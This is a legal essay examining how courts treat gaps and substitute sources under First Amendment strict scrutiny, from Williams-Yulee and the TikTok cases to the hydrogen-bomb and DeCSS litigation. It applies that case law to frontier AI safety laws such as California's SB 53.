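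Finally, he objected that Yulee's argument would let Florida ban personal requests for money only if it banned all requests for money in judicial campaigns. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to force that "all-or-nothing choice" on the state or to punish it for leaving more ways to speak, especially when nothing suggested that its stated reason was a pretext.

### The dissents and the charge of dilution

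Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision and accused the majority of applying only "the appearance of strict scrutiny". Citing footnote 9 of his opinion in *Brown*, he wanted Florida to prove that banning these requests would improve public confidence "not just a little bit, but significantly". He argued that Florida had offered no such proof. Americans had elected judges for two centuries, he noted, but rules against personal requests dated only from 1972. Nine of the 39 states that elect judges still allowed the requests, and he said nobody had suggested that the public trusted those states' courts any less.

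He also accused Roberts of changing the state's interest to suit each gap in the rule. Roberts had relied on the pressure a donor feels to explain why candidates differ from committees, but left that pressure out when he discussed mass mailings like Yulee's, which are not aimed at anyone in particular. Roberts had also worried that a candidate would appear to remember who gave, but he dropped that concern when he discussed thank-you notes. This is a strong objection, because a state that can redefine its interest for each gap can always deny that the omitted harm is comparable. If a legislature says its AI rule exists to prevent deaths from biological weapons, a court should assess the harm from open-weight models against that interest, and not against a narrower one such as regulating the conduct of large companies.

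Scalia thought it was absurd that the rule did not cover personal favors. Yulee could not ask a lawyer for a few dollars to print pamphlets, but she could ask the same lawyer for a personal loan or the firm's luxury suite at the football stadium. He asked whether anyone could seriously think it looked worse for a candidate to request $25 for her campaign than $25 for herself. He took this as a sign that Florida's real motive was hostility to judicial campaigning, and noted that the American Bar Association, which wrote the model for the rule, opposes electing judges at all.

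Scalia's broader theory was that the First Amendment works partly as an "Equal Protection Clause for ideas". In *Carey v. Brown* (1980), for instance, the Court had struck down a ban on picketing homes that exempted labor disputes, because the state could not show that labor pickets disturbed residents any less. Scalia concluded that lawmakers may limit their attack on a problem to certain times or places, but not to certain messages. In an example he took from *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), a state could limit an obscenity ban to some media or markets, but not to obscenity that contains offensive political messages.

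That distinction could help a state defend an AI rule. A rule that bars frontier models from giving weapons instructions but omits smaller models treats the same message differently depending on its source. Its gap is closer to a choice among media or markets than to a choice among ideas. But the state could not rely on the distinction heavily, because obscenity has no constitutional protection, and in *Brown*, where the speech was protected, Scalia himself condemned California for restricting games but not books, cartoons or films.

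The other dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court were more concerned that Florida restricted too much. Justice Kennedy imagined two honest lawyers competing for a vacant judgeship. Supporters of the well-known one form a fundraising committee without being asked, while the obscure one knows nobody who could raise money and may not ask even a close friend for a donation. He called the majority opinion "a casebook guide to eviscerating strict scrutiny". Justice Alito wrote that the rule was "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag", because it covered newspaper advertisements, requests for any amount and requests to people who would never have a case before the court.

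*Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that many commentators thought the Court had applied a "heavily watered-down" form of strict scrutiny in *Williams-Yulee*. It counts the case as only the third in which the Court upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free speech challenge. Calvert is more concerned with underinclusiveness, which he thinks Roberts left too subjective.

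The votes partly support the charge of dilution. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, whose vote the majority needed, did not join the part of the opinion that chose strict scrutiny, because she would not have applied such an exacting test to judicial elections. Justice Breyer joined the whole opinion but wrote that he regards the levels of scrutiny as guidelines, not tests to apply mechanically. A challenger could also argue, as Scalia suggested, that judges were unusually sympathetic to a law protecting judges' reputation.

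Still, five justices signed the section on gaps, which twice describes its rules as applying "even under strict scrutiny". The Court has since applied those rules well outside judicial elections. The weaker part of the precedent is Roberts's reliance on intuition. He accepted without data that personal requests do more damage than committee requests, but a court probably would not accept without data that one AI model is more dangerous than another. People have long experience of feeling awkward when someone important asks them for money, but not of what a language model adds to a would-be terrorist's abilities, and researchers can test what it adds.

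### TikTok under strict scrutiny

In April 2024 Congress passed a law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The Act named TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, which is subject to Chinese law. It barred other companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States after 270 days, unless the president found by then that a sale had ended Chinese control. Under a general procedure, the president could also designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if they posed a significant threat to national security. This procedure applied only to companies whose apps had more than a million monthly users, and it excluded companies running apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

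The government defended the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on its 170 million American users and could secretly manipulate what they saw. The first reason has nothing to do with the content of speech, but the second arguably does, so in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) the federal appeals court in Washington assumed, without deciding, that strict scrutiny applied. It upheld the provisions on TikTok anyway. This decision is therefore more useful than the Supreme Court's later one to a state whose AI rule faces strict scrutiny.

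TikTok argued that data could not be the government's real concern, because other companies with operations in China also collect Americans' data. The judges replied that Congress had passed a companion law limiting foreign adversaries' access to data from commercial brokers, and that the president could use the general procedure against other apps. TikTok had also failed to name any comparable platform with equivalent ties to the Chinese government. Even if it had, the judges said, Congress could focus on its most pressing concern. They relied on more than the government's word that TikTok was that concern, since officials had investigated the company for years under two presidents and spent more than two of those years negotiating over a possible security agreement.

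TikTok also argued that the exclusion for review apps was so broad that the general procedure would probably never apply to anyone. The D.C. Circuit saw the exclusion as a good-faith effort to limit that procedure to the greatest risks. Congress could have left the procedure out and dealt with TikTok alone, so the court also thought it wrong to infer a bad motive from an imperfect attempt to do more.

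The court then said that the doctrine's main purpose is to make sure that the stated interest "actually underlies the law". A gap invalidates a law only if the law gives such "ineffective or remote support" to its goals, or such "limited incremental support", that it cannot fairly be said to advance any substantial interest. This standard is lenient, but a challenger can still argue that a law is futile. A developer would say that a weapons rule gives only limited incremental support if most of the people it turns away can get the same help elsewhere. The state would answer that stopping even one competent attacker could save thousands of lives. The D.C. Circuit's wording does not settle who is right.

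The court was also unusually deferential about facts when it applied strict scrutiny. The government had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it knew that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content elsewhere at China's request. The judges accepted the government's prediction that the company would try to comply if China asked. Following *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, they gave great weight to the "informed judgment" of Congress and the executive on national security, and called their own conclusion "fact-bound". A state legislature that had held two hearings on AI could not expect the same deference.

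Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He noted that after a sale China could still publish its own videos on TikTok, even through disguised accounts. He treated this as a sign of how little speech the law restricted, since it stopped China only from secretly controlling what the app recommended. A challenger might instead call China's continued access a gap in a law against foreign influence.

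### TikTok's "special characteristics"

Six weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) without applying strict scrutiny. No justice dissented. In an unsigned opinion, the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied and relied on the danger to users' data. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress had targeted Chinese control of the app and TikTok could not escape the law by changing what it published.

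TikTok argued that the law should face strict scrutiny because it singled out one speaker. The justices agreed that such laws are often a disguised way to control content. But they said strict scrutiny is unnecessary when "some special characteristic" of the speaker justifies the different treatment, a rule they took from *Turner* and an earlier case about newspaper taxes. For TikTok, the Court relied on the combination of the platform's scale, the sensitivity of the data and a foreign adversary's ability to get it. Collecting data was not enough by itself to make TikTok special, since many companies do it.

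A state could argue that frontier developers also have a special characteristic, because their models can do things other models cannot. But in the TikTok case the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law targeting any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. It also warned that it was ruling on new technology in a hurry, a week after hearing argument. A frontier AI rule would usually define a class of companies rather than name one, so it would look less like an attack on a particular speaker. The state would still need to show that the characteristic it chose is real and relates to the harm.

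TikTok argued that the law was underinclusive because it exempted apps just as capable of collecting Americans' data, including apps that the definition left out because users did not share content on them. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in one paragraph, which repeated the rules from *Williams-Yulee* but also contrasted the case with *Brown*, where California had no persuasive reason for its choice. Congress, the Court said, had "good reason to single out TikTok". So even under the easier test, the Court asked why the government had drawn the line where it did.

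The objection closest to an AI developer's argument about substitutes came from TikTok, which said China was unlikely to demand its data because China had "more effective and efficient means" of getting the information. There was evidence that China had other means, and the D.C. Circuit had listed several, including the theft of personnel files from the federal government and of financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency. But both the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court treated China's record of collecting data as evidence that it would want more. The Supreme Court added that it owed substantial deference to Congress's predictions under *Turner*, and that TikTok had given no basis for calling this prediction unreasonable.

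That answer would not work as well for weapons instructions. Data sets add to one another, so a spy who already has someone's credit history still learns something new from their location and contacts, but a person who already has a good set of instructions gains little from a second copy. China's thefts from other sources did not make TikTok's data useless to it, but a capable open-weight model might make a covered chatbot's help largely redundant. TikTok had also argued that China was unlikely to bother asking for the data, and the Court answered in terms of that likelihood. It did not decide what happens when a challenger proves that the people a law is meant to stop can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

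Justice Neil Gorsuch came closer to that question in a separate opinion. He wrote that he did not know whether the law would achieve its goals, because a determined adversary "may just seek to replace one lost surveillance application with another", but he voted to uphold it. He seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought the interest was compelling and the remedy appropriate whatever the level of scrutiny. A state could cite him for the view that a law can satisfy the First Amendment even if its targets may find a way around it. But he wrote only for himself, called his observations tentative, and was discussing a possible future replacement, not one already available for free.

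### Why Texas could leave out search engines

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. The pornography industry's trade association challenged the law, arguing in part that children could find the same material through search engines and on social media. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Kagan and two others dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply.

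Justice Thomas, who had harshly criticized Gilbert's sign rules, rejected the argument about gaps in the Texas law in one paragraph. He began with the words "under intermediate scrutiny" and repeated the rules from *Williams-Yulee* that the Court had quoted in the TikTok case. He also found that Texas had a reasonable basis for each omission. The law had no special exemption for social media. Most social media sites escape it because less than a third of their content is sexual, and Texas could reasonably think that sites with a higher proportion are less suitable for children. The law expressly exempted search engines, but Texas could reasonably conclude that regulating them made less sense because they have less control over the sites they link to than a pornography site has over its own pages.

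Only the point about proportions concerns how much harm an omitted site does. A child can find the same explicit video through a search engine, so the exemption for search engines is based on who can sensibly be held responsible. The same reasoning could justify leaving out some open-weight developers. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot control how others use their copies, so a state might think it pointless to require the company to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Under *Paxton* that could be a sufficient reason. But it is not evidence that the downloaded model is less dangerous, which a state would have to show if it had to disprove comparable harm.

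### What a state could still use under strict scrutiny

The rules in *Williams-Yulee* apply to other strict scrutiny cases because the Court adopted them under that test. The TikTok opinion's contrast with *Brown* suggests that a state needs a believable reason for where it draws the line under either strict or intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires a better reason, connected to the amount or kind of harm and supported by evidence.

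A state could also cite the D.C. Circuit's view that a gap in a law's coverage invalidates the law only when it shows that the stated purpose is false or leaves the law with very little effect. This authority is weaker because courts elsewhere do not have to follow it, and the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected the D.C. Circuit's account of strict scrutiny when it reviewed the case.

A state defending a content-based AI safety rule would lack three advantages that the government had in the 2025 TikTok case, or have them in a much weaker form. First, the Court deferred to Congress's predictions under *Turner*, but it refused California that deference in *Brown*. Second, the Court asked only whether the government would achieve its interest "less effectively" without the TikTok law, so a modest improvement was probably enough. Under strict scrutiny the restriction must be actually necessary,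 and footnote 9 of *Brown* casts doubt on whether marginal gains suffice. Third, TikTok's special characteristics helped the government avoid strict scrutiny. Once a court had found the state's rule content-based, the state could use a similar argument to explain the gap in the rule's coverage, but not to get the easier test.

Since these decisions, trial judges have continued to strike down laws because of gaps in what they cover. In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, one of two such rulings from December 2025, a federal judge considered an Arkansas law against social media algorithms that deliver content likely to lead to suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse. As Calvert recounts, the judge objected that Netflix could show a drama depicting a suicide while YouTube could be liable for showing a user clips of it. An AI developer would make the same complaint about a rule that punished it for an answer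 that would be lawful from a smaller model.

The other ruling, *NetChoice v. Murrill*, concerned a Louisiana law that required age checks and parental consent on certain social media platforms with at least five million account holders. The judge objected that a child could freely see the same harmful material on a platform with 4,999,999. Any numerical threshold leaves out similar cases just below it, and *Williams-Yulee* does not require perfect tailoring. But a platform's number of account holders is a poor measure of how harmful a particular post is to the child who reads it. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to defend if the state could show that models above it give more dangerous help than those below.

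## Can the state restrict what is already available elsewhere?

The judges who blocked the Arkansas and Louisiana social media laws both objected that users could find the same material in places the laws did not cover. A stronger version of this objection is that a restriction achieves nothing when the people it targets can get the same thing from another source. Publishers have argued this about the names of suspects and crime victims, pornography, the design of the hydrogen bomb, software for decrypting DVDs and files for printing guns. They have won about as often as they have lost, and courts have never settled on one rule for all of these cases.

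### Names that other people could repeat

In 1978 two West Virginia newspapers learned of a shooting from a police radio and got the young suspect's name from witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. The papers printed the name, and radio stations broadcast it. A state law made it a crime for a newspaper to name a juvenile offender without a court's written permission, and a grand jury indicted the papers. The Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co*. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the newspapers' rights outweighed the state's interest in protecting juveniles. He added that the law would not have achieved its purpose even if that interest had been of the highest order, because it restricted only newspapers.

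*Daily Mail* also set out a test that closely resembles strict scrutiny. If a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may not punish it for publishing unless the punishment serves a need "of the highest order". Ten years later the Court applied that test to the publication of a name the government itself had released.

In October 1983 a woman reported to the sheriff's department in Jacksonville, Florida, that a stranger had robbed and raped her. The department put a report with her full name in its pressroom, where it did not restrict access. A trainee at the *Florida Star*, a weekly with a circulation of about 18,000, copied the report, and the paper printed her name against its own policy. Florida law barred anyone from publishing the name of a victim of a sexual offense in an "instrument of mass communication". She sued, and a jury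 awarded her $100,000. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award by six votes to three in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989).

Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion contains the Court's clearest statement of the futility argument. Punishing the press for spreading information that is already public, he wrote, is "relatively unlikely to advance the interests" behind the punishment. He thought restricting further release would rarely serve a meaningful public interest. But he was mainly concerned with information the government had released, and he found it highly anomalous to punish anyone other than the source of the release.

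The Court in *Florida Star* did not find the article harmless, and the evidence suggested that it had done a great deal of harm. The woman, whom the Court called B.J.F., testified that she heard about the article from fellow workers and acquaintances. A man telephoned her mother several times and threatened to rape B.J.F. again. She moved house, changed her phone number and sought police protection. Anyone could have read the report in the pressroom, but probably very few people would have. The case is therefore better authority for making the government bear the consequences of its own mistake than for the factual claim that a second publication never matters. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Florida had at least tried to keep such names secret.

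Marshall also relied on the law's failure to cover someone who maliciously spread a victim's name by word of mouth, although gossip among her neighbors and colleagues could be as devastating as a newspaper story read by strangers. He wrote that a state that takes the extraordinary step of punishing truthful publication must apply its ban evenhandedly, "to the smalltime disseminator as well as the media giant". Florida could not defend its selective ban by arguing that it brought partial relief. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law's incomplete coverage was enough to decide the case. In his view, a law cannot be protecting an interest of the highest order when it leaves "appreciable damage" to that interest unprohibited.

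This is hard to reconcile with *Williams-Yulee*, which lets a state address one part of a problem at a time. The two decisions are consistent if the important fact in *Florida Star* was that gossip could hurt a victim as much as the newspaper did. Marshall's remark about partial relief goes further, and a challenger could still quote it. But he called the holding limited and left open whether a state could ever punish truthful publication. One of his examples was publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

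### Pornography hosted abroad

Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act in 1998, after the Supreme Court struck down its first attempt to keep online pornography from children. Under the Act, commercial web publishers faced six months in prison and a $50,000 fine for posting material harmful to minors. They had a defense if they had tried to keep minors out, for example by requiring a credit card. Web publishers and civil liberties groups won an injunction before anyone was prosecuted, and the Supreme Court upheld it by a 5–4 vote in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Justice Kennedy's majority opinion applied strict scrutiny.

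One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material harmful to minors came from overseas, where the Act did not apply. Kennedy added that American publishers could move their operations abroad if the law took effect. He used the foreign share to compare the Act with filters, software that parents can install to block explicit pages from any country, and did not conclude that the Act was useless. A commission that the Act created had scored filters at 7.4 or 6.5 for effectiveness, depending on the type, against 5.9 for adult identification and 5.5 for credit cards. Kennedy wrote that the question was whether the Act would reach more harmful material than the less restrictive alternatives, not whether it would reach some.

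The government argued that filters already existed, so the Act could only add to the protection they gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters block 95 of every 100 explicit pages a child might see, and that the Act would remove two of the remaining five. A court that took existing filters as its baseline would credit the Act with those two pages. Kennedy rejected that baseline because almost any restriction on speech adds something to existing protection. The government had to show that filters were less effective than the Act, and it had not done so.

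The case went back for a trial in 2006, and in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007) Judge Lowell Reed found that about half of all sexually explicit websites were foreign. Of the pages sampled from search indexes, 55.8 percent of Google's and 44.4 percent of MSN's were hosted abroad. The American share of free adult sites had fallen from 60 to 42 percent in five years. The National Research Council, in a study commissioned by Congress, noted estimates that as many as 75 percent of adult membership sites were foreign, and concluded that even strict enforcement would probably have only a marginal effect on what was available in the United States.

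According to other figures from the government's expert, only 11.6 percent of the explicit pages that search engines returned for a random sample of search terms were foreign, as were 12.6 percent of those returned for the most popular terms. Reed dismissed these figures as irrelevant because they did not show how many foreign sites existed. That seems too quick. Search results are a better guide to what a child is likely to come across now, while the number of sites better indicates what a determined teenager could turn to if the American sites were no longer accessible. A court judging a claim of futility needs to know both, because a substitute that hardly anyone finds does little to reduce a law's effect.

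Reed held that the Act was underinclusive because it did not apply abroad. The Act also covered only the web, and not other ways of sending files, because the Supreme Court had found the earlier law too broad partly for covering much more of the internet. Reed pointed out that broadening the Act would probably have made it overbroad too, but that its narrow scope made it less effective than filters. He did not count the omission of other ways of sending files against the government, because the government had defined its interest as protecting children from material on the web. That definition did not excuse the Act's failure to cover foreign websites, which were also on the web.

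In 2008 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed that the Act was unconstitutional but was unsure whether the gap was a fault in itself. The judges noted that nothing suggested Congress wanted to favor foreign pornographers, and that enforcing American judgments abroad would have been difficult or impossible. But they also noted that the law missed half of its targets when filters would have reached them, which might suggest that Congress had some other motive. They left the question open because the Act failed on other grounds.

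The judges were sure that the foreign sites made filters the better tool. The government's lawyer defended a "belt-and-suspenders" approach in which the Act would back up the filters. The judges accepted the opposing lawyers' reply that if the belt works at least as well, the government cannot prosecute people for not wearing suspenders. They also reasoned that visitors who did not want to identify themselves could go to foreign sites instead, so American publishers would lose legitimate readers under the Act. The availability of substitutes therefore both lowered the law's benefit and raised its burden on speech.

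The Act never took effect. But these rulings help a challenger less than one might expect from the 50 percent figure, because the courts considered foreign sites mainly when comparing the Act with a less restrictive measure that could reach them. A challenger who can point to a foreign source, but not to another way of dealing with it, has a weaker case. Intermediate scrutiny, which the Court applied to Texas's age checks in *Paxton*, does not require that comparison.

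### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has won a dispute over whether restricting weapons information was futile, under a standard even harder to meet than ordinary strict scrutiny. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical details. The government sued to stop the magazine from publishing the technical parts. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional, and the government had to show a danger of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

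The magazine argued that Morland had used only material open to any diligent researcher. Judge Robert Warren (1979) rejected this in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that were not in the public literature. He also found that any parts that were public were scattered among other designs and guesses, and that nobody had published such a comprehensive, accurate and detailed account. Morland had needed enough expertise to tell the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions, and a reader of his article would not need to repeat that work.

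Warren thought the injunction could buy time, because the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not claim that the article alone would enable someone to build one, which takes heavy industry and a team of gifted scientists. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a seemingly elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that it took about a year for anyone to notice. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the United States first exploded one, which made him doubt that the information was as easy to find as the magazine said. On this reasoning, a restriction can have value even if it only delays access to information.

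In June the magazine returned to court with better evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which had been on open shelves in the library of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the three concepts the government considered the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. Librarians had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the mistake, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had seen them. He held that, as a matter of law, the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. He also dismissed recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine as speculative, because they mentioned ideas that might or might not matter, while Morland stated which ones did.

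The distinction between scattered and assembled material is persuasive when assembling it takes real skill, as it did for Morland. It would be much weaker for instructions that any patient reader could put together in an afternoon. Warren's treatment of the library reports is more doubtful. A report on an open shelf is not speculative or scattered, and he let the government benefit from not knowing who had read it. He relied on the rule that releasing classified information once does not bind the government if a further release would endanger national security. When he first granted the injunction in March, he had stressed a "disparity of risk", reasoning that a wrong decision against the magazine would damage a cherished right, while a wrong decision against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation. In *Brown*, by contrast, uncertainty counted against the state. The Court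 was also harsher about the government's own carelessness in *Florida Star*, ten years after Warren's ruling, although the information in that case was far less dangerous.

No higher court reviewed the injunction. Other newspapers published the information, and the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*. By Morland's account, the magazine ran his article unaltered in November, six months late. The injunction bought some time, as Warren had hoped, but it could not stop other people from working out the information and printing it. The ruling is weak authority because it was a single trial judge's preliminary decision, but it remains the fullest discussion by an American court of why technical knowledge can be dangerous to publish even when much of it is already public.

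### Code for decrypting DVDs

Film studios scramble DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In September 1999, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, a 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two other people took apart a licensed player's software to learn how the scrambling worked. They used what they learned to write DeCSS, a small program that unlocks DVDs so that they can be copied. It spread quickly across the internet, and courts in New York and California disagreed about whether an injunction could still be effective.

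In New York, the studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, under a federal copyright law that forbids trafficking in tools that bypass copy protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan (2000) held that the law was content-neutral as applied to computer programs and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny. The defendants argued that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already everywhere, but Kaplan ordered them to stop posting the program and linking to sites that offered it.

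Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he thought that if wide copying defeated an injunction, anyone who feared being sued would have good reason to get others to copy the material first. These defendants had done something similar when he temporarily barred them from posting DeCSS, urging others to post it and linking to the copies. By analogy, he wrote, a court may stop someone who threatens to burn a pasture even if a wildfire is coming and part of the grass has already burned. He wrote that the defendants' busy website did new harm each day because someone who did not have the program might get it there.

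The comparison works as long as an injunction can still prevent some harm. Kaplan had evidence that it could, although he set a low standard by relying on the possibility that one more person *might* get the program. The defendants also argued that other tools could unlock DVDs just as well. He found that DeCSS worked on a wider range of discs, that no credible evidence showed any other tool to be faster or easier, and that the number of pirated films apparently on offer had risen sharply after it appeared. He added that even good alternatives would not have helped the defendants, because the same law would have made those tools illegal. A federal appeals court affirmed his decision in 2001, also under intermediate scrutiny.

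The California case involved the same program but a different legal interest. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the scrambling system, sued Andrew Bunner and others for publishing its trade secrets, and a trial judge ordered them to stop. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court treated the order as content-neutral and held that it did not violate the right to free speech, provided that state trade secret law justified it. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide that point. Justice Carlos Moreno would have ruled for Bunner without sending the case back.

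Bunner's lawyers, in a brief signed by Wiebe (2003), said that people with no connection to him or to the program's creators had republished DeCSS throughout the world. Bunner won in the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004). The judges relied on evidence that an eager audience had copied this secret so fast and so widely that anyone interested could have it. They did not hold that posting a secret online always destroys it. On this evidence, the association could not show that it still had a secret or, as LexPlug's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* summarizes the rule, that Bunner's own disclosure would harm it further before trial. Without that harm, the order restricted more speech than necessary.

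The New York and California cases differ mostly because the laws involved protected different things. A trade secret stops being one when everybody knows it, so wide circulation destroyed the interest the association was suing to defend. A film studio still owns its copyright after a thousand people have copied the film, and the next copy may still cost it a sale. A state's interest in preventing deaths likewise stays just as strong after dangerous information gets out, but the state still has to show that restricting one source would save anyone. *Bunner* helps with that question because the judges looked at how far the program had spread and asked what the defendant would add.

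### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a plastic single-shot pistol with a 3D printer. People downloaded them roughly 100,000 times within days. The State Department then warned the company that putting such files online, where foreigners could get them, might count as exporting weapons data without permission. The company took the files down, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny because the export rules were aimed at foreign access to weapons data, not at anyone's message. The judge refused to let the company resume posting while the case continued.

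A federal appeals court affirmed by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), without deciding whether the company was likely to win on free speech. The majority weighed a temporary loss of speech against possibly permanent damage to national security. It reasoned that files the company posted during the lawsuit would stay online essentially forever, even if the government won in the end, and cited the pistol files, which were still online. The company also had new files it had not yet released. Because nobody can recall a file after its release, the majority treated the wide availability of the old files, usually an argument against restriction, as a reason to hold back the new ones. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the rules were content-based and should have faced strict scrutiny.

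In a 2018 settlement, the government agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued to stop this, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the change under the law on how agencies make decisions. When the company told him that the files were already online, he answered that offering them on a well-known website could still do harm, even if a skilled user could already find them in a remote corner of the internet. An appeals court later ended the case because Congress had barred judges from reviewing the government's decision. Lasnik's point is still sensible for people who lack the skill or patience to search, but much weaker for experts.

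The argument from ease of access also faces a difficulty in *Florida Star*, where Marshall wrote that when important free speech interests are at stake, "the mass scope of disclosure is not an acceptable surrogate for injury". A state relying on this argument should therefore show both that a popular source reaches more people than an obscure one and that some of those additional people would do harm and would not have found the material otherwise.

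### Lawful sources and fast copying

The results of these cases follow a pattern, though none of the courts described it as a rule. The government lost in *Daily Mail*, *Florida Star* and the cases on the Child Online Protection Act, where the law left broadcasters, gossips or foreign websites free to spread the same material. The government or the studios won in the cases on the bomb, DVDs in New York and, at least at first, gun files, where the same law applied to other people in the country who published the same thing online. In those cases, the material was available elsewhere because of imperfect enforcement, mistakes or foreign copies, not because the legislature had chosen to leave a domestic publisher free. *Bunner* is the exception, because Bunner won even though trade secret law could have applied to the other posters too.

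The pattern helps explain Kaplan's worry about rewarding the fastest copiers. A publisher who breaks a law, or encourages others to break it, should not escape the law by pointing to the copies that spread as a result. That reasoning does not apply to a company that had nothing to do with the other source, and the case for applying it is weaker still when the legislature has chosen to leave that source unregulated. Such a company is not profiting from its own wrongdoing, and it can ask why the state needs to silence one speaker while another may lawfully supply the same thing. An AI developer that had never published its own model's parameters could ask the same question.

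The state would then need evidence about the substitutes, and courts have disagreed about who loses when that evidence is lacking. In *Ashcroft*, the record had a serious gap on how well filters worked. Under strict scrutiny the government had the burden of filling that gap, so it lost at that stage. In *Progressive*, nobody knew whether foreign agents had read the library reports, and the magazine lost. Warren may have resolved the doubt against the magazine because the federal government was claiming a threat to national security and he saw a risk of annihilation. Of the two cases, *Ashcroft* is the Supreme Court precedent. Kennedy also wanted the parties there to update the facts before a final decision, because the trial judge had made his findings in 1999 and the number of internet hosts had risen from 36.7 million to 233.1 million by 2004.

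## Which developers and models do frontier AI rules leave out?

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier developers. Both laws apply to open-weight and closed models alike, but exclude any model trained with too little computing power. The federal government's voluntary testing program reportedly exempts open-weight models, and in June 2026 the government used export controls against a single company. A court would examine officials' reasons for each of these choices, and some choices were much better explained than others.

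### California's thresholds and duties

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Act concerns foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning by the developer, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For example, a hypothetical model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the Act, but the Act covers it once its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it.

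Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

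Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Their release reports must summarize their risk assessments, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Smaller companies that train frontier models have some duties under the Act but do not face that penalty.

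SB 53 does not prohibit a model from giving any particular answer or require a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model. Its closest thing to a limit on release is the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. If a large developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that fails a certain test, the state can penalize it for breaking that promise.

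A First Amendment challenge to SB 53 would therefore mostly be about compelled disclosure. That weakens the substitutes argument, because a downloadable model from another company might give the same help with a weapon as a chatbot, but the public can't learn from it how the chatbot's developer manages risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require disclosure of facts instead of judgments. By that standard, the basic report is fairly safe from challenge and the summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. Those summaries are also among the duties that SB 53 imposes on the fewest companies, so the law leaves out the most companies where a court is most likely to apply strict scrutiny.

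### California's reasons

In its findings, the legislature explained its focus on the frontier by citing a need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

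This is close to the step-by-step approach that *Williams-Yulee* allows. But it assumes that models behind the frontier are not yet dangerous enough to regulate, and a challenger could try to disprove that. If the challenger succeeded, the state's own findings would support the argument that the law has a serious gap.

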